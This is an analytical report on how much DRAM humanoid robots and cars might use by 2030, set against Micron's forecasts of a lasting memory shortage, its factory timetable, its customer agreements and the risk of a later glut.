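The memory could pay for itself quickly if it made the robot more reliable. Raising the robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% would avoid about nine failures in a shift of 960 items. If each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50, so avoiding nine saves $22.50 a shift. Going from 32GB to 200GB costs about $2,270, which the owner would recover in roughly 100 shifts, or five months at one shift each weekday. On these numbers, price is not a good reason for a maker to leave the memory out.

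The calculation assumes that a large model on the robot would bring that improvement, and nobody has published a test of that assumption. Nvidia's toy-assembly experiment comes closest, but its reasoning model could have run off the robot.

The extra memory probably wouldn't be worth the price for a warehouse. Giving 50 robots an extra 168GB each would cost about $113,000. The owner could put that money toward a shared server, where a single H200 would read a model's weights about 18 times as fast as Thor does.

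The technical case for 200GB is stronger in a home robot, but the owner is less able to pay for it. A household that buys a $20,000 robot doesn't save a worker's wage, and $2,700 of extra memory would raise the price by about 14%, before any profit for the maker. Some buyers would pay that for privacy or for a robot that works without internet. Most would probably accept a cheaper robot that relied on a data center for harder tasks.

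## How many robots there may be and how much of the world's DRAM they would use

Even if every humanoid robot sold in 2030 had 200GB of DRAM, they would probably use less than half a percent of that year's world output. The highest of the main forecasts is 1.2 million robots a year, and DRAM makers could produce the memory for all of them in little more than a day. Ordinary cars already use several times as much DRAM in total.

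### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in 2025. Omdia's figure was about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts the number at more than 18,000.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, 22,000 from Counterpoint and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's count as nearly 25,000. The firms may be using different definitions. IDC, for example, includes humanoids on wheels.

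Sales are growing fast by any of these counts. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about three times its figure for 2025.

Few of these robots do work that might need 200GB. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were used for entertainment, research and recording training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total. Unitree alone shipped more than 7,000, mostly its small G1, which sells well to universities. A robot that performs dance routines at events mainly needs a good balance controller, which uses very little memory.

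### Forecasts for 2030

TechSpot wrote in October that estimates for 2030 range from 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year, but didn't say whose they were. The low and high figures match forecasts from two American banks.

The low end matches Goldman Sachs's base case of more than 250,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, almost all for industry. That forecast probably dates from January 2024, because it relies on the same 40% fall in costs as a report Goldman Sachs (2024) published that month. If so, it is almost three years old, and makers have shipped most of the world's humanoids since then.

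The high end matches a Bank of America forecast from March 2026, described in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank expected shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 figure already looks too high, because if IDC's first-half count is right, makers would have to ship another 65,000 in the second half to reach it.

Several newer forecasts fall between the two. In April IDC forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June Morgan Stanley raised its 2030 forecast for China alone from 262,000 to 446,000. According to a Shanghai Stock Exchange news item (2026), that forecast covers only sales to outside customers, so it leaves out prototypes and robots that a company builds for its own factories.

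China accounted for 77.9% of the humanoid robot shipments IDC counted in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). If China had the same share in 2030, Morgan Stanley's figure of 446,000 for China would correspond to about 570,000 worldwide.

Berg Insight, a Swedish research firm, has the most cautious forecast. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports that Berg expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to grow 63.7% a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040. That increase would take 15 years at that rate, but 2026 to 2040 is only 14, so the 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025. Steady growth from 2025 would bring shipments to about 190,000 in 2030.

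| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Sales in 2030 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg Insight | September 2026 | about 190,000, if growth is steady | world |
| Goldman Sachs | probably January 2024 | more than 250,000 | world |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 | China |
| Counterpoint Research | 2026 | about 500,000, implied by its DRAM forecast | world |
| IDC | April 2026 | more than 510,000 | world |
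| Bank of America | March 2026 | 1.2 million | world |

These are all yearly sales. They could easily be too low, since forecasters keep raising their numbers. Morgan Stanley doubled its 2026 forecast for China to 28,000 robots in January, then raised it to 50,000 in June.

Forecasts of what the robots would be used for have been less accurate. Bank of America's report cited a Counterpoint projection that warehousing, car making and other manufacturing would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing took only 18%. Buyers have wanted more robots than expected, but mainly for shows and research, and that demand may not last until the robots are good enough for factories.

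### Morgan Stanley's 930 million robots

TechSpot also cites Morgan Stanley for a global market of 930 million units, worth $5 trillion a year, by 2050. The 930 million is the number of robots in use, though it could easily be read as annual sales. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) projects just over a billion humanoids in use by 2050, about 930 million of them in industrial and commercial work and 80 million in homes. The bank has since raised its estimate of the market's value to $7.5 trillion. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) also describes the billion robots as an "installed base".

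If makers sold 930 million robots in one year with 200GB of DRAM each, they would need 186 billion gigabytes, more than four times what the world's DRAM factories can make in 2026. If 930 million were instead the total number in use, and each robot lasted ten years, replacing them would take 93 million robots and about 19 billion gigabytes a year.

Neither figure is much use for estimating 2030. Morgan Stanley expects adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s, with just 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*.

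### World DRAM output in 2030

The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, citing industry experts, put the world's 2026 DRAM capacity at 40 exabytes, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). An exabyte (EB) is a billion gigabytes, or 1,000 petabytes (PB). Actual output may be somewhat lower, because a gigabyte of HBM takes about four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

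Forecasts of growth vary more. Commercial Times expected capacity to grow by 10 to 15% a year. According to 鲍, Micron said in September that the industry's bit shipments, the total amount of memory sold, would grow by around 25% in 2026.

Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* reports two estimates of how much DRAM output could grow by 2030. SK Hynix says it can at most double its output by then. An analyst at Citrini, an investment research firm, estimates that the four largest makers could raise output from 2 million silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 4.8 million at the end of 2030, before allowing for defective chips.

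Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. If the whole industry grew at that rate, it would make 80EB in 2030. Growth of 10% a year would give 59EB, and 25% would give 98EB.

### The robots' share

At 200GB each, the two ends of TechSpot's range work out as follows:

250,000 robots × 200GB = 50PB, or 0.06% of 80EB

1,200,000 robots × 200GB = 240PB, or 0.3% of 80EB

The assumed growth rate of DRAM output has little effect on the share robots would use. With 1.2 million robots, the share is 0.41% if output grows by 10% a year and 0.25% if it grows by 25%. The amount of memory in each robot matters more. Counterpoint's forecast implies about 500,000 robots with an average of 39GB each, which would use about 20PB, or 0.02% of output.

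The sums are also small by Micron's standards. At late-2026 prices, 200GB costs about $2,700, so 1.2 million robots would need $3.2 billion of DRAM a year. Micron's DRAM business reportedly took in more than $100 billion in the financial year that ended in September. Even if Micron supplied all the robots' DRAM, that revenue would rise by about 3%.

Working backwards from a share of output gives the number of robots Micron would need:

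| Share of 80EB | DRAM | Robots a year with 200GB each | Robots a year with 39GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800PB | 4 million | 21 million |
| 5% | 4,000PB | 20 million | 103 million |
| 10% | 8,000PB | 40 million | 205 million |

For robots to use 1% of the world's DRAM, there would have to be more than three times as many as the 1.2 million Bank of America expects. Sales would have to triple every year from 50,000 in 2026 to reach 4 million in 2030. That is conceivable, since sales are on course to triple this year, but that pace gets harder to sustain as the numbers rise, and none of the forecasters expects it to continue. IDC forecasts that sales will nearly double each year. Robots could also reach 1% if each had more memory, but 1.2 million robots would need 667GB apiece.

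### Cars

Cars already use much more DRAM than humanoids are likely to use in 2030. Micron puts the average car at about 16GB. If carmakers sell about 90 million cars a year, those cars use 1,440PB, or 3.6% of the industry's capacity in 2026. That is six times as much as 1.2 million robots with 200GB each would use.

Micron's "physical AI" also includes L4 vehicles, but there may not be many of them by 2030 either. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* projects about 35,000 robotaxis and 25,000 driverless trucks on American roads in 2030. These are vehicles in use, so yearly sales would be lower. At 200GB each, all 60,000 would use 12PB of DRAM, less than a quarter of what even 250,000 humanoids would use.

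The forecast covers only the United States, and China could have a larger fleet. If the whole world had ten times as many L4 vehicles as Goldman expects in the United States, and makers built all 600,000 in 2030, they would use 120PB of DRAM, or 0.15% of output. For L4 vehicles to use 1%, makers would have to sell 4 million a year, about one in every 22 new cars. Robotaxi companies are unlikely to buy that many by 2030, so L4 would have to spread to privately owned cars.

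Small increases in the DRAM in ordinary cars would have a larger effect. Each extra gigabyte in the average new car adds 90PB a year, so an extra 2.7GB per car would use as much DRAM as 1.2 million humanoids. Micron said in March that carmakers were adding L2+ systems "at an accelerating pace".

Micron's comparison with L4 cars suggests that an L2+ car has roughly 20 to 30GB. If half of all new cars in 2030 were L2+ models with 30GB and the rest still had 16GB, the average would be 23GB and the total 2,070PB.

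| Buyer in 2030 | DRAM | Share of 80EB |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 humanoids with 39GB | 20PB | 0.02% |
| 250,000 humanoids with 200GB | 50PB | 0.06% |
| 600,000 L4 vehicles with 200GB | 120PB | 0.15% |
| 1.2 million humanoids with 200GB | 240PB | 0.3% |
| 90 million cars with 16GB | 1,440PB | 1.8% |
| 90 million cars averaging 23GB | 2,070PB | 2.6% |

The extra 630PB in the last row is more than two and a half times what 1.2 million humanoids would need. Even so, cars would use a smaller share of the world's DRAM than they do now. If output doubles by 2030, the average car would need 32GB for cars to keep their 3.6% share.

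### Memory in data centers

A per-robot memory figure excludes the memory developers use to train the robots. IDC attributes much of the recent improvement in robot movement to reinforcement learning in simulation, where a virtual robot learns by trial and error on data-center processors. Developers also train vision-language-action models on these processors.

A training cluster can need as much memory as a large fleet of robots. The H200 processors that ran ScaleVLA, the large research model, have 141GB of HBM each. A cluster of 10,000 would have 1.4PB, as much as about 7,000 robots with 200GB each. HBM takes four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so the same capacity could have produced enough standard DRAM for about 28,000 such robots. That is more than IDC's count of all humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.

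The comparison is rough, because a cluster lasts for years and can train other kinds of models. But it suggests that robotics could raise demand for data-center memory well before robots themselves use much. Micron would presumably count those sales under data centers, where they would be hard to distinguish from other sales.

Robots would use very little DRAM compared with data centers. The research firm Gartner expects servers to take 38% of DRAM bits in 2026 (Pant, 2026, *Forecast*). Wccftech's *SK Hynix Warns DRAM Supply Growth Will Lag Demand Through 2028* gives an estimate of 53% by 2030. If total output is 40EB in 2026 and 80EB in 2030, servers would go from using about 15EB to 42EB. That increase of 27EB is more than 100 times what 1.2 million humanoids would need. An error of one percentage point in the 2030 estimate would equal the demand from 4 million robots.

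### What could matter by 2030, and what only later

Ordinary cars with better driver assistance are the only machines in this group likely to use more than 1% of the world's DRAM in 2030. That supports Mehrotra's statement about physical AI only if he counts those cars, and in September he mentioned them only for comparison. If he meant only L4 cars and robots, the forecasts don't support him unless private buyers adopt L4 cars quickly.

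Humanoids will probably take longer to use much of the world's DRAM, partly because memory output will keep growing. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million humanoid shipments a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026). At 200GB each, those robots would need 520PB. If DRAM output kept doubling every four years, it would reach about 190EB by then, and the robots would use less than 0.3% of it.

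The 26 million robots that Berg forecasts for 2040 would use a noticeable share of the world's DRAM output. At 200GB each, they would need 5,200PB, which is 1.1% of output if it keeps doubling every four years, or 2.5% if growth slows to 10% a year after 2030. Robots might well have more than 200GB by then, which would raise both percentages.

SK Hynix also seems to expect robots later than Micron does. In October it predicted that demand from self-driving cars and robotics would further strain supply after 2030, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*. The shipment forecasts for humanoids fit that timing much better than the end of this decade.

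## How the claim fits Micron's forecast of a lasting shortage

Robots contribute almost nothing to the shortage that Micron forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Data centers are causing it, and Micron expects robots to become important buyers only toward the end of the decade, when several of the factories it is now building should be producing in volume. The claim about robots therefore has little bearing on how long memory stays scarce, and more on who will buy those factories' output.

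### The forecast and its revisions

Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, quotes Mehrotra's September forecast that supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Mehrotra added that Micron could not see when supply and demand would return to balance, even counting all the new factory space the industry plans. Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) gives the forecast more plainly: "In calendar 2027 as well as 2028, we see demand exceeding supply."

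Mehrotra compared 2027 and 2028 with 2026 and did not say whether 2028 would be worse than 2027. He also did not predict a shortage in any particular year after 2028, so the forecast would still be right if supply caught up in 2029. Micron doesn't know when the shortage will end, but that doesn't mean it expects the shortage to go on indefinitely.

Micron was less pessimistic earlier in the year. In March it expected supply to stay tight "beyond calendar 2026". In June it expected tight supply beyond 2027, though it still thought supply would improve gradually in 2028. In September it said it expected both 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026. Swain notes that earlier industry forecasts had expected balance to return in 2028.

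The June and September forecasts can both be right if supply improves in 2028 while demand rises even faster. But a customer who heard in June that some relief was coming in 2028 would have planned differently after the September call.

Micron raised its forecasts for both supply and demand, so disappointing output doesn't explain the change. In March it expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in 2026, and by September it had raised that to around 25%. In March it expected the number of servers sold in 2026 to grow by about 11 to 14%. In September, 鲍 reports, it expected growth in the high teens in both 2026 and 2027.

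Customers' orders also point to a severe shortage. In late November, Kota Nosaka, the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were getting about half the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. If demand really were twice supply and stopped growing now, output growing by 25% a year would take just over three years to catch up, until around the end of 2029.

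Real demand is probably less than double, because customers in a shortage often order more than they need, hoping to get enough. When the shortage eases, they cancel the excess and demand seems to vanish. Micron's order books may therefore make the shortage look deeper and longer than it is.

EconoTimes reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker that buys memory, has quoted lead times of more than 40 weeks and said memory shortages may persist through the second half of 2028. As a buyer, it has less to gain than Micron from emphasizing a shortage, although it can also use the shortage to justify raising its own prices.

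### Why supply can't catch up quickly

Data centers are buying more servers and putting more memory in many of them. AI models are getting larger, people give them longer inputs, and each server handles more users at once, all of which require more memory. In March, Micron expected data centers to account for more than half of the industry's DRAM and flash demand in 2026, for the first time. Gartner's estimate that servers will take 38% of DRAM bits is lower, possibly because it leaves out flash and some AI hardware.

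Part of this demand is for HBM, the stacked DRAM beside AI processors. S&P Global (2026) reports that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is rising with each generation. (Wafers are the silicon discs from which makers cut chips.) Suppose a maker with 100 wafers moves ten of them from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Those ten produce at most a third as many gigabytes, so total output falls by almost 7% even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

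Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028, so this pressure on supply will continue. It affects robots directly because the LPDDR in their computers competes with HBM for the same wafers.

Makers can also increase output by moving to a newer manufacturing process that fits more bits on each wafer, but these gains are getting smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*, Micron's next process should start mass production in the second half of 2027 and store about 25% more bits in the same area than the current one. If Micron converted every factory within two years, which would be fast, the new process would add about 12% a year to its output, less than half the growth Micron expects from the industry in 2026.

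Scott DeBoer, Micron's president and chief technology and products officer, said at an event in October that DRAM was "nearing atomic limits", although he was confident that the current flat design would last several more generations. Micron is also working on DRAM with cells stacked in several layers, as in flash memory. None of this will increase supply much before 2029.

The rest of the growth requires more wafers, and therefore new factories. Micron blames slow construction on a shortage of skilled workers, complicated permits and the need for more electricity. More money doesn't solve these problems quickly, as Fortune (2026) points out about HBM. Manufacturers have also given DRAM some of the factory space they had planned for flash, so the storage robots need is getting scarcer along with the memory.

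Even a finished factory can't supply customers immediately. In a September interview reported in 赵's *美光高管：存储决定AI上限*, Sumit Sadana, a senior adviser to Mehrotra, said that memory goes through about 2,000 steps in the factory and reaches the customer about five months after production starts.

Supply can grow quickly and still fall short of demand. Micron expects flash shipments to grow by around 25% in both 2027 and 2028, and still expects flash to be scarce in both years. If DRAM output grew at that rate too, it would be 56% higher in 2028 than in 2026. If phone, PC and car makers bought the same amount of DRAM in 2028 as in 2026, data centers would have to buy between two and two and a half times their 2026 amount to use the rest. The exact multiple depends on whether data centers' starting share of the market is half or Gartner's 38%.

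Micron's forecast therefore depends on data centers' memory purchases continuing to grow by around 50% a year, or by somewhat less if customers who can't get enough memory now buy more. That has been a reasonable expectation during the AI boom, but it is demanding, and it is the assumption most likely to fail.

### When new factories and robots should arrive

The table combines Micron's September timetable for its new factories with the dates that matter for robots.

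| Year | Micron's view of supply | New output from Micron | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | tight | no new factory | Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments |
| 2027 | much tighter than 2026 | Singapore HBM packaging (early in the year); first new Idaho factory and Tongluo, Taiwan (middle of the year) | Agility plans to deliver 1,000 robots |
| 2028 | much tighter than 2026 | Singapore flash factory (second half); second new Idaho factory and Hiroshima, Japan (end of the year) | mass production of Micron's EIM robot memory may start |
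| 2029 | no forecast | second Idaho factory and Hiroshima increase production | – |
| 2030 | no forecast | first New York factory | forecasts run from 190,000 to 1.2 million humanoids |

These are dates for the first output, except at Tongluo, where Micron expects meaningful shipments by then. Mehrotra said new factories usually take several more quarters to make a significant difference. The first Idaho factory should therefore add noticeably to supply in 2028 and the second in 2029 or 2030, while New York will add little before 2031.

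Tongluo is quicker because Micron bought an existing factory there from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. In March, Micron expected meaningful shipments from Tongluo in its 2028 financial year, which starts in September 2027. By September, it expected them in the middle of 2027. Buying a building saves years, but few suitable ones are for sale.

Micron's Hiroshima expansion may add less supply than its size suggests. The expansion makes room for newer processes that need more equipment per wafer, so part of the extra space will go toward producing the same number of wafers with more bits on each. EconoTimes reports that equipment will start arriving in the second half of 2028, leaving little time to meet the target of first output by the end of that year.

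Sadana's account fits this timetable. He expected meaningful new supply to start arriving in 2028 and grow in the following years, and said the industry would need some time to find a new balance.

### Who will buy the later output

These dates suggest that Micron's claim about robots is mostly about its market after 2028. Until then, data centers can use everything Micron makes, so the company doesn't need sales to robot makers to keep its factories busy. From 2029 on, it will have a lot more memory to sell, and robot makers could be among the buyers.

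That is an inference from the timetable. Micron has not said that it is building factories for robots, but two remarks from September support the connection. Mehrotra listed humanoid robots among the markets that Micron's factories in Virginia, Idaho and New York would supply, along with data centers, phones, cars, medicine and defense. Sadana said that in the 2030s each humanoid would have hundreds of gigabytes of DRAM and several terabytes of flash, and that humanoids would become one of the largest product markets ever.

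Sadana's timing is more cautious than "200GB by 2030" and fits the forecasts for humanoid sales better.

Micron's capital spending is a poor measure of how much it is counting on robots. Sadana said the company spent a little over $13 billion in its 2025 financial year and would spend twice that in 2026 and more than $45 billion in 2027. By the end of September, it planned to spend at least $50 billion in 2027. It has also raised its planned US investment from $200 billion to $250 billion.

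In March the company attributed the increase for 2027 to HBM and other DRAM. Micron also doesn't have to decide now which customers its new factories will supply. Its American sites will make memory for servers, phones and cars as well as HBM, and memory makers can shift production between these products. In 2031 the same factory could supply robots or data centers, depending on how well robots sold.

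The strategic customer agreements are a better test, because they commit customers to buying a certain volume. Micron had signed 26 of these agreements by September. It expects them to cover more than 35% of its revenue until 2030, and they represent about $150 billion of future sales.

Micron named no robot makers among the customers for the first 16 agreements. Mehrotra did not break down the new total by industry when he gave it in September, so one of the ten later agreements could be with a company that makes robots. But Micron has announced no agreement for robots, and none of the published terms depend on robots.

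Most of the agreements run until the end of 2030 and a few until 2031, but the three-year agreements that car companies had signed by June 2026 should expire by the middle of 2029. Cars are the main part of physical AI today, and carmakers have mostly not committed to buying memory in the years when Micron expects physical AI to become important.

This has ordinary explanations. Carmakers usually plan around a particular model, and most of the car-industry customers in June were small. Robot makers have even less reason to sign early, because few of them know how many robots they will sell in 2030 or how much memory each will need. The lack of robot contracts is therefore weak evidence about how many robots there will be. It does show that Micron's plans are firmly based on data centers and that robots would be an addition.

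Robots would add little to DRAM demand at first. Even 1.2 million humanoids a year with 200GB each would need only about 12,000 of the roughly 2 million wafers that DRAM makers start each month. A single large factory can process several times 12,000 wafers a month.

### The case for a glut

The memory market has repeatedly gone from shortage to glut. When prices are high, every maker starts building factories, which open two or three years later at about the same time. A memory factory costs so much to build that its owner loses less by running it at full capacity than by leaving it idle, even at low prices, so all the makers keep producing and prices collapse. They then stop building, which leads to the next shortage.

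Demand for PCs and phones fell after the pandemic while customers still had memory in stock. Micron's revenue halved to $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, and it lost $5.8 billion. In September 2026, its quarterly revenue was more than three times its revenue for all of financial 2023.

Other makers didn't survive their gluts. The Japanese company Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year, acquiring the Hiroshima site it is now expanding. Sadana said that only a few DRAM makers are left of the more than 20 that existed in the early 1990s. He was explaining why supply is so tight, but the same history also shows the risk of adding capacity during a boom.

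Micron has a lot to lose if memory prices fall. In its June 2026 results, the unit that sells to car and industrial customers reported a gross margin of 79%, up from 26% a year earlier, and revenue of $4.6 billion, up from $1.1 billion. A return to mid-2025 prices would remove most of that revenue increase, even if customers kept buying as much memory.

Micron's rivals are building too. Samsung decided in late 2025 to resume work on a fifth plant at Pyeongtaek, with production planned for 2028, and SK Hynix is building a large new site at Yongin. Around the same time, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) through a stock market listing. American export controls restrict the equipment CXMT can buy, which limits how quickly it can catch up in HBM. But it can add to the supply of ordinary DRAM, and the Chinese government may want it to keep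 growing even when profits are poor.

If the four largest makers reached the 4.8 million wafers a month that Citrini's analyst thinks possible, and each wafer held 10% more bits every year, output would reach an annual rate of about 140EB by the end of 2030, compared with 80EB if output only doubled. Growth in HBM would reduce the 140EB, and some of the planned factories will be late. But an expansion near that size would almost certainly end the shortage, unless data centers' demand for memory grew just as fast.

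Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, thinks AI has changed the market without necessarily ending its cycles. *Micron's memory boom* (Vellante, 2026) starts from the premise that a lasting change and a strong cycle can happen at the same time. Fortune wrote similarly in June that AI may have altered the cycle without ending it. Neither forecasts a glut in a particular year, but both are more cautious than Micron about treating the boom as permanent.

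Vellante points out that Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60% in one reported quarter, while the number of bits it shipped barely grew. Revenue that depends so heavily on price can disappear much faster than revenue from selling more memory. The increases have since become smaller. Micron's DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage in the quarter it reported in September, and TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter.

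High prices are also reducing demand. Micron expects sales of PCs and phones to fall, possibly by more than 10% each in 2026. Swain reports that TrendForce found cloud companies and server makers had moved some servers from 96GB and 128GB memory modules to 32GB and 64GB ones. Lower demand could end the shortage sooner than the factory dates suggest. Any glut that followed would also be milder, because many of these buyers would go back to larger modules once they could afford them.

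### What the contracts would do in a glut

Micron's answer to the history of gluts is the strategic customer agreements. Sadana said that past agreements lasted a year and customers bought what they wanted if Micron had it. The new ones bind both sides. About three quarters of the revenue Micron expects from the 26 agreements has defined pricing, usually with a minimum and a maximum. Micron and its customers will regularly negotiate the rest at market prices.

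In June Micron said the minimum prices would give it a gross margin well above its quarterly peak in any earlier cycle, which was around 60% in 2018. If customers kept to the agreements, a glut would hurt Micron much less than the last one did.

It is harder to judge whether customers would keep to the agreements. They have backed them with $32 billion, about a fifth of the $150 billion they have promised to spend. A profitable cloud company would probably honor its contract, since it also needs Micron's goodwill in the next shortage. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centers and could no longer fill them might choose to forfeit its deposit, and Micron might accept a lower price rather than sue one of its largest customers.

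The agreements also can't create demand. A customer that has to take memory it doesn't need will use it up before buying more, and may sell some of it. Other buyers would then pay less for the part of Micron's output that no agreement covers. The present agreements cover more than 35% of revenue, which leaves up to about 65% exposed to lower prices, though Micron eventually wants them to cover at least half.

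Micron could also slow its expansion if demand weakened in 2028, by finishing its new buildings but putting off buying the equipment for them. Most of the extra spending planned for 2027 is for buildings, and equipment accounts for a large part of a factory's total cost. In March, Micron said it would adjust its supply plans to the market and to customers' demand. This makes a glut less likely than the headline investment figures alone would indicate, provided that Micron's rivals show the same restraint, which they often haven't.

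### Whether robots could replace data centers

A glut would be most likely around 2029, when the second Idaho factory, Hiroshima and several of the rivals' new factories should all be increasing production. If data centers bought less memory that year, demand from robots would fall far short of making up the difference.

Suppose that the world's DRAM output doubles between 2026 and 2030, which would make it about 67EB in 2029. Servers would take roughly half, or 33EB, judging by the estimates of their share in 2026 and 2030. If server makers then cut their purchases by 20%, they would leave 6.6EB for someone else to buy:

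6.6 billion GB ÷ 200GB = 33 million robots

Even the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America forecasts for 2030, a year later, would use less than 4% of the surplus. Memory could also go unsold without the data centers cutting their purchases. On the same assumptions, output would grow by almost 11EB between 2028 and 2029, and someone would have to buy the extra memory.

Phones are a more realistic outlet. If phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, another 5.5GB in each would use 6.6EB. They could make that change within a year or two of prices falling, because they already have the customers and the designs. Cars would need another 73GB each to use the same amount, which is far too much for a typical car, though they could use part of it.

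Robot sales might also fall along with data-center spending. Humanoid makers rely on investors who believe in AI, on models trained in data centers and, in many cases, on Nvidia's computers. If companies cut data-center spending because AI earned less than they hoped, investors would probably be less willing to fund robots that don't yet make a profit. Robots would be a better hedge if data centers cut back for another reason, such as a lack of electricity or models that needed much less memory. Even then, makers would need years to build and sell tens of millions of robots.

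If the shortage gave way to a glut, 200GB of DRAM could again cost only a few hundred dollars, and a manufacturer might put that much in each robot just to leave room for better software later. Micron's figure for a single robot could therefore come true sooner if its forecast of a lasting shortage turned out to be wrong.
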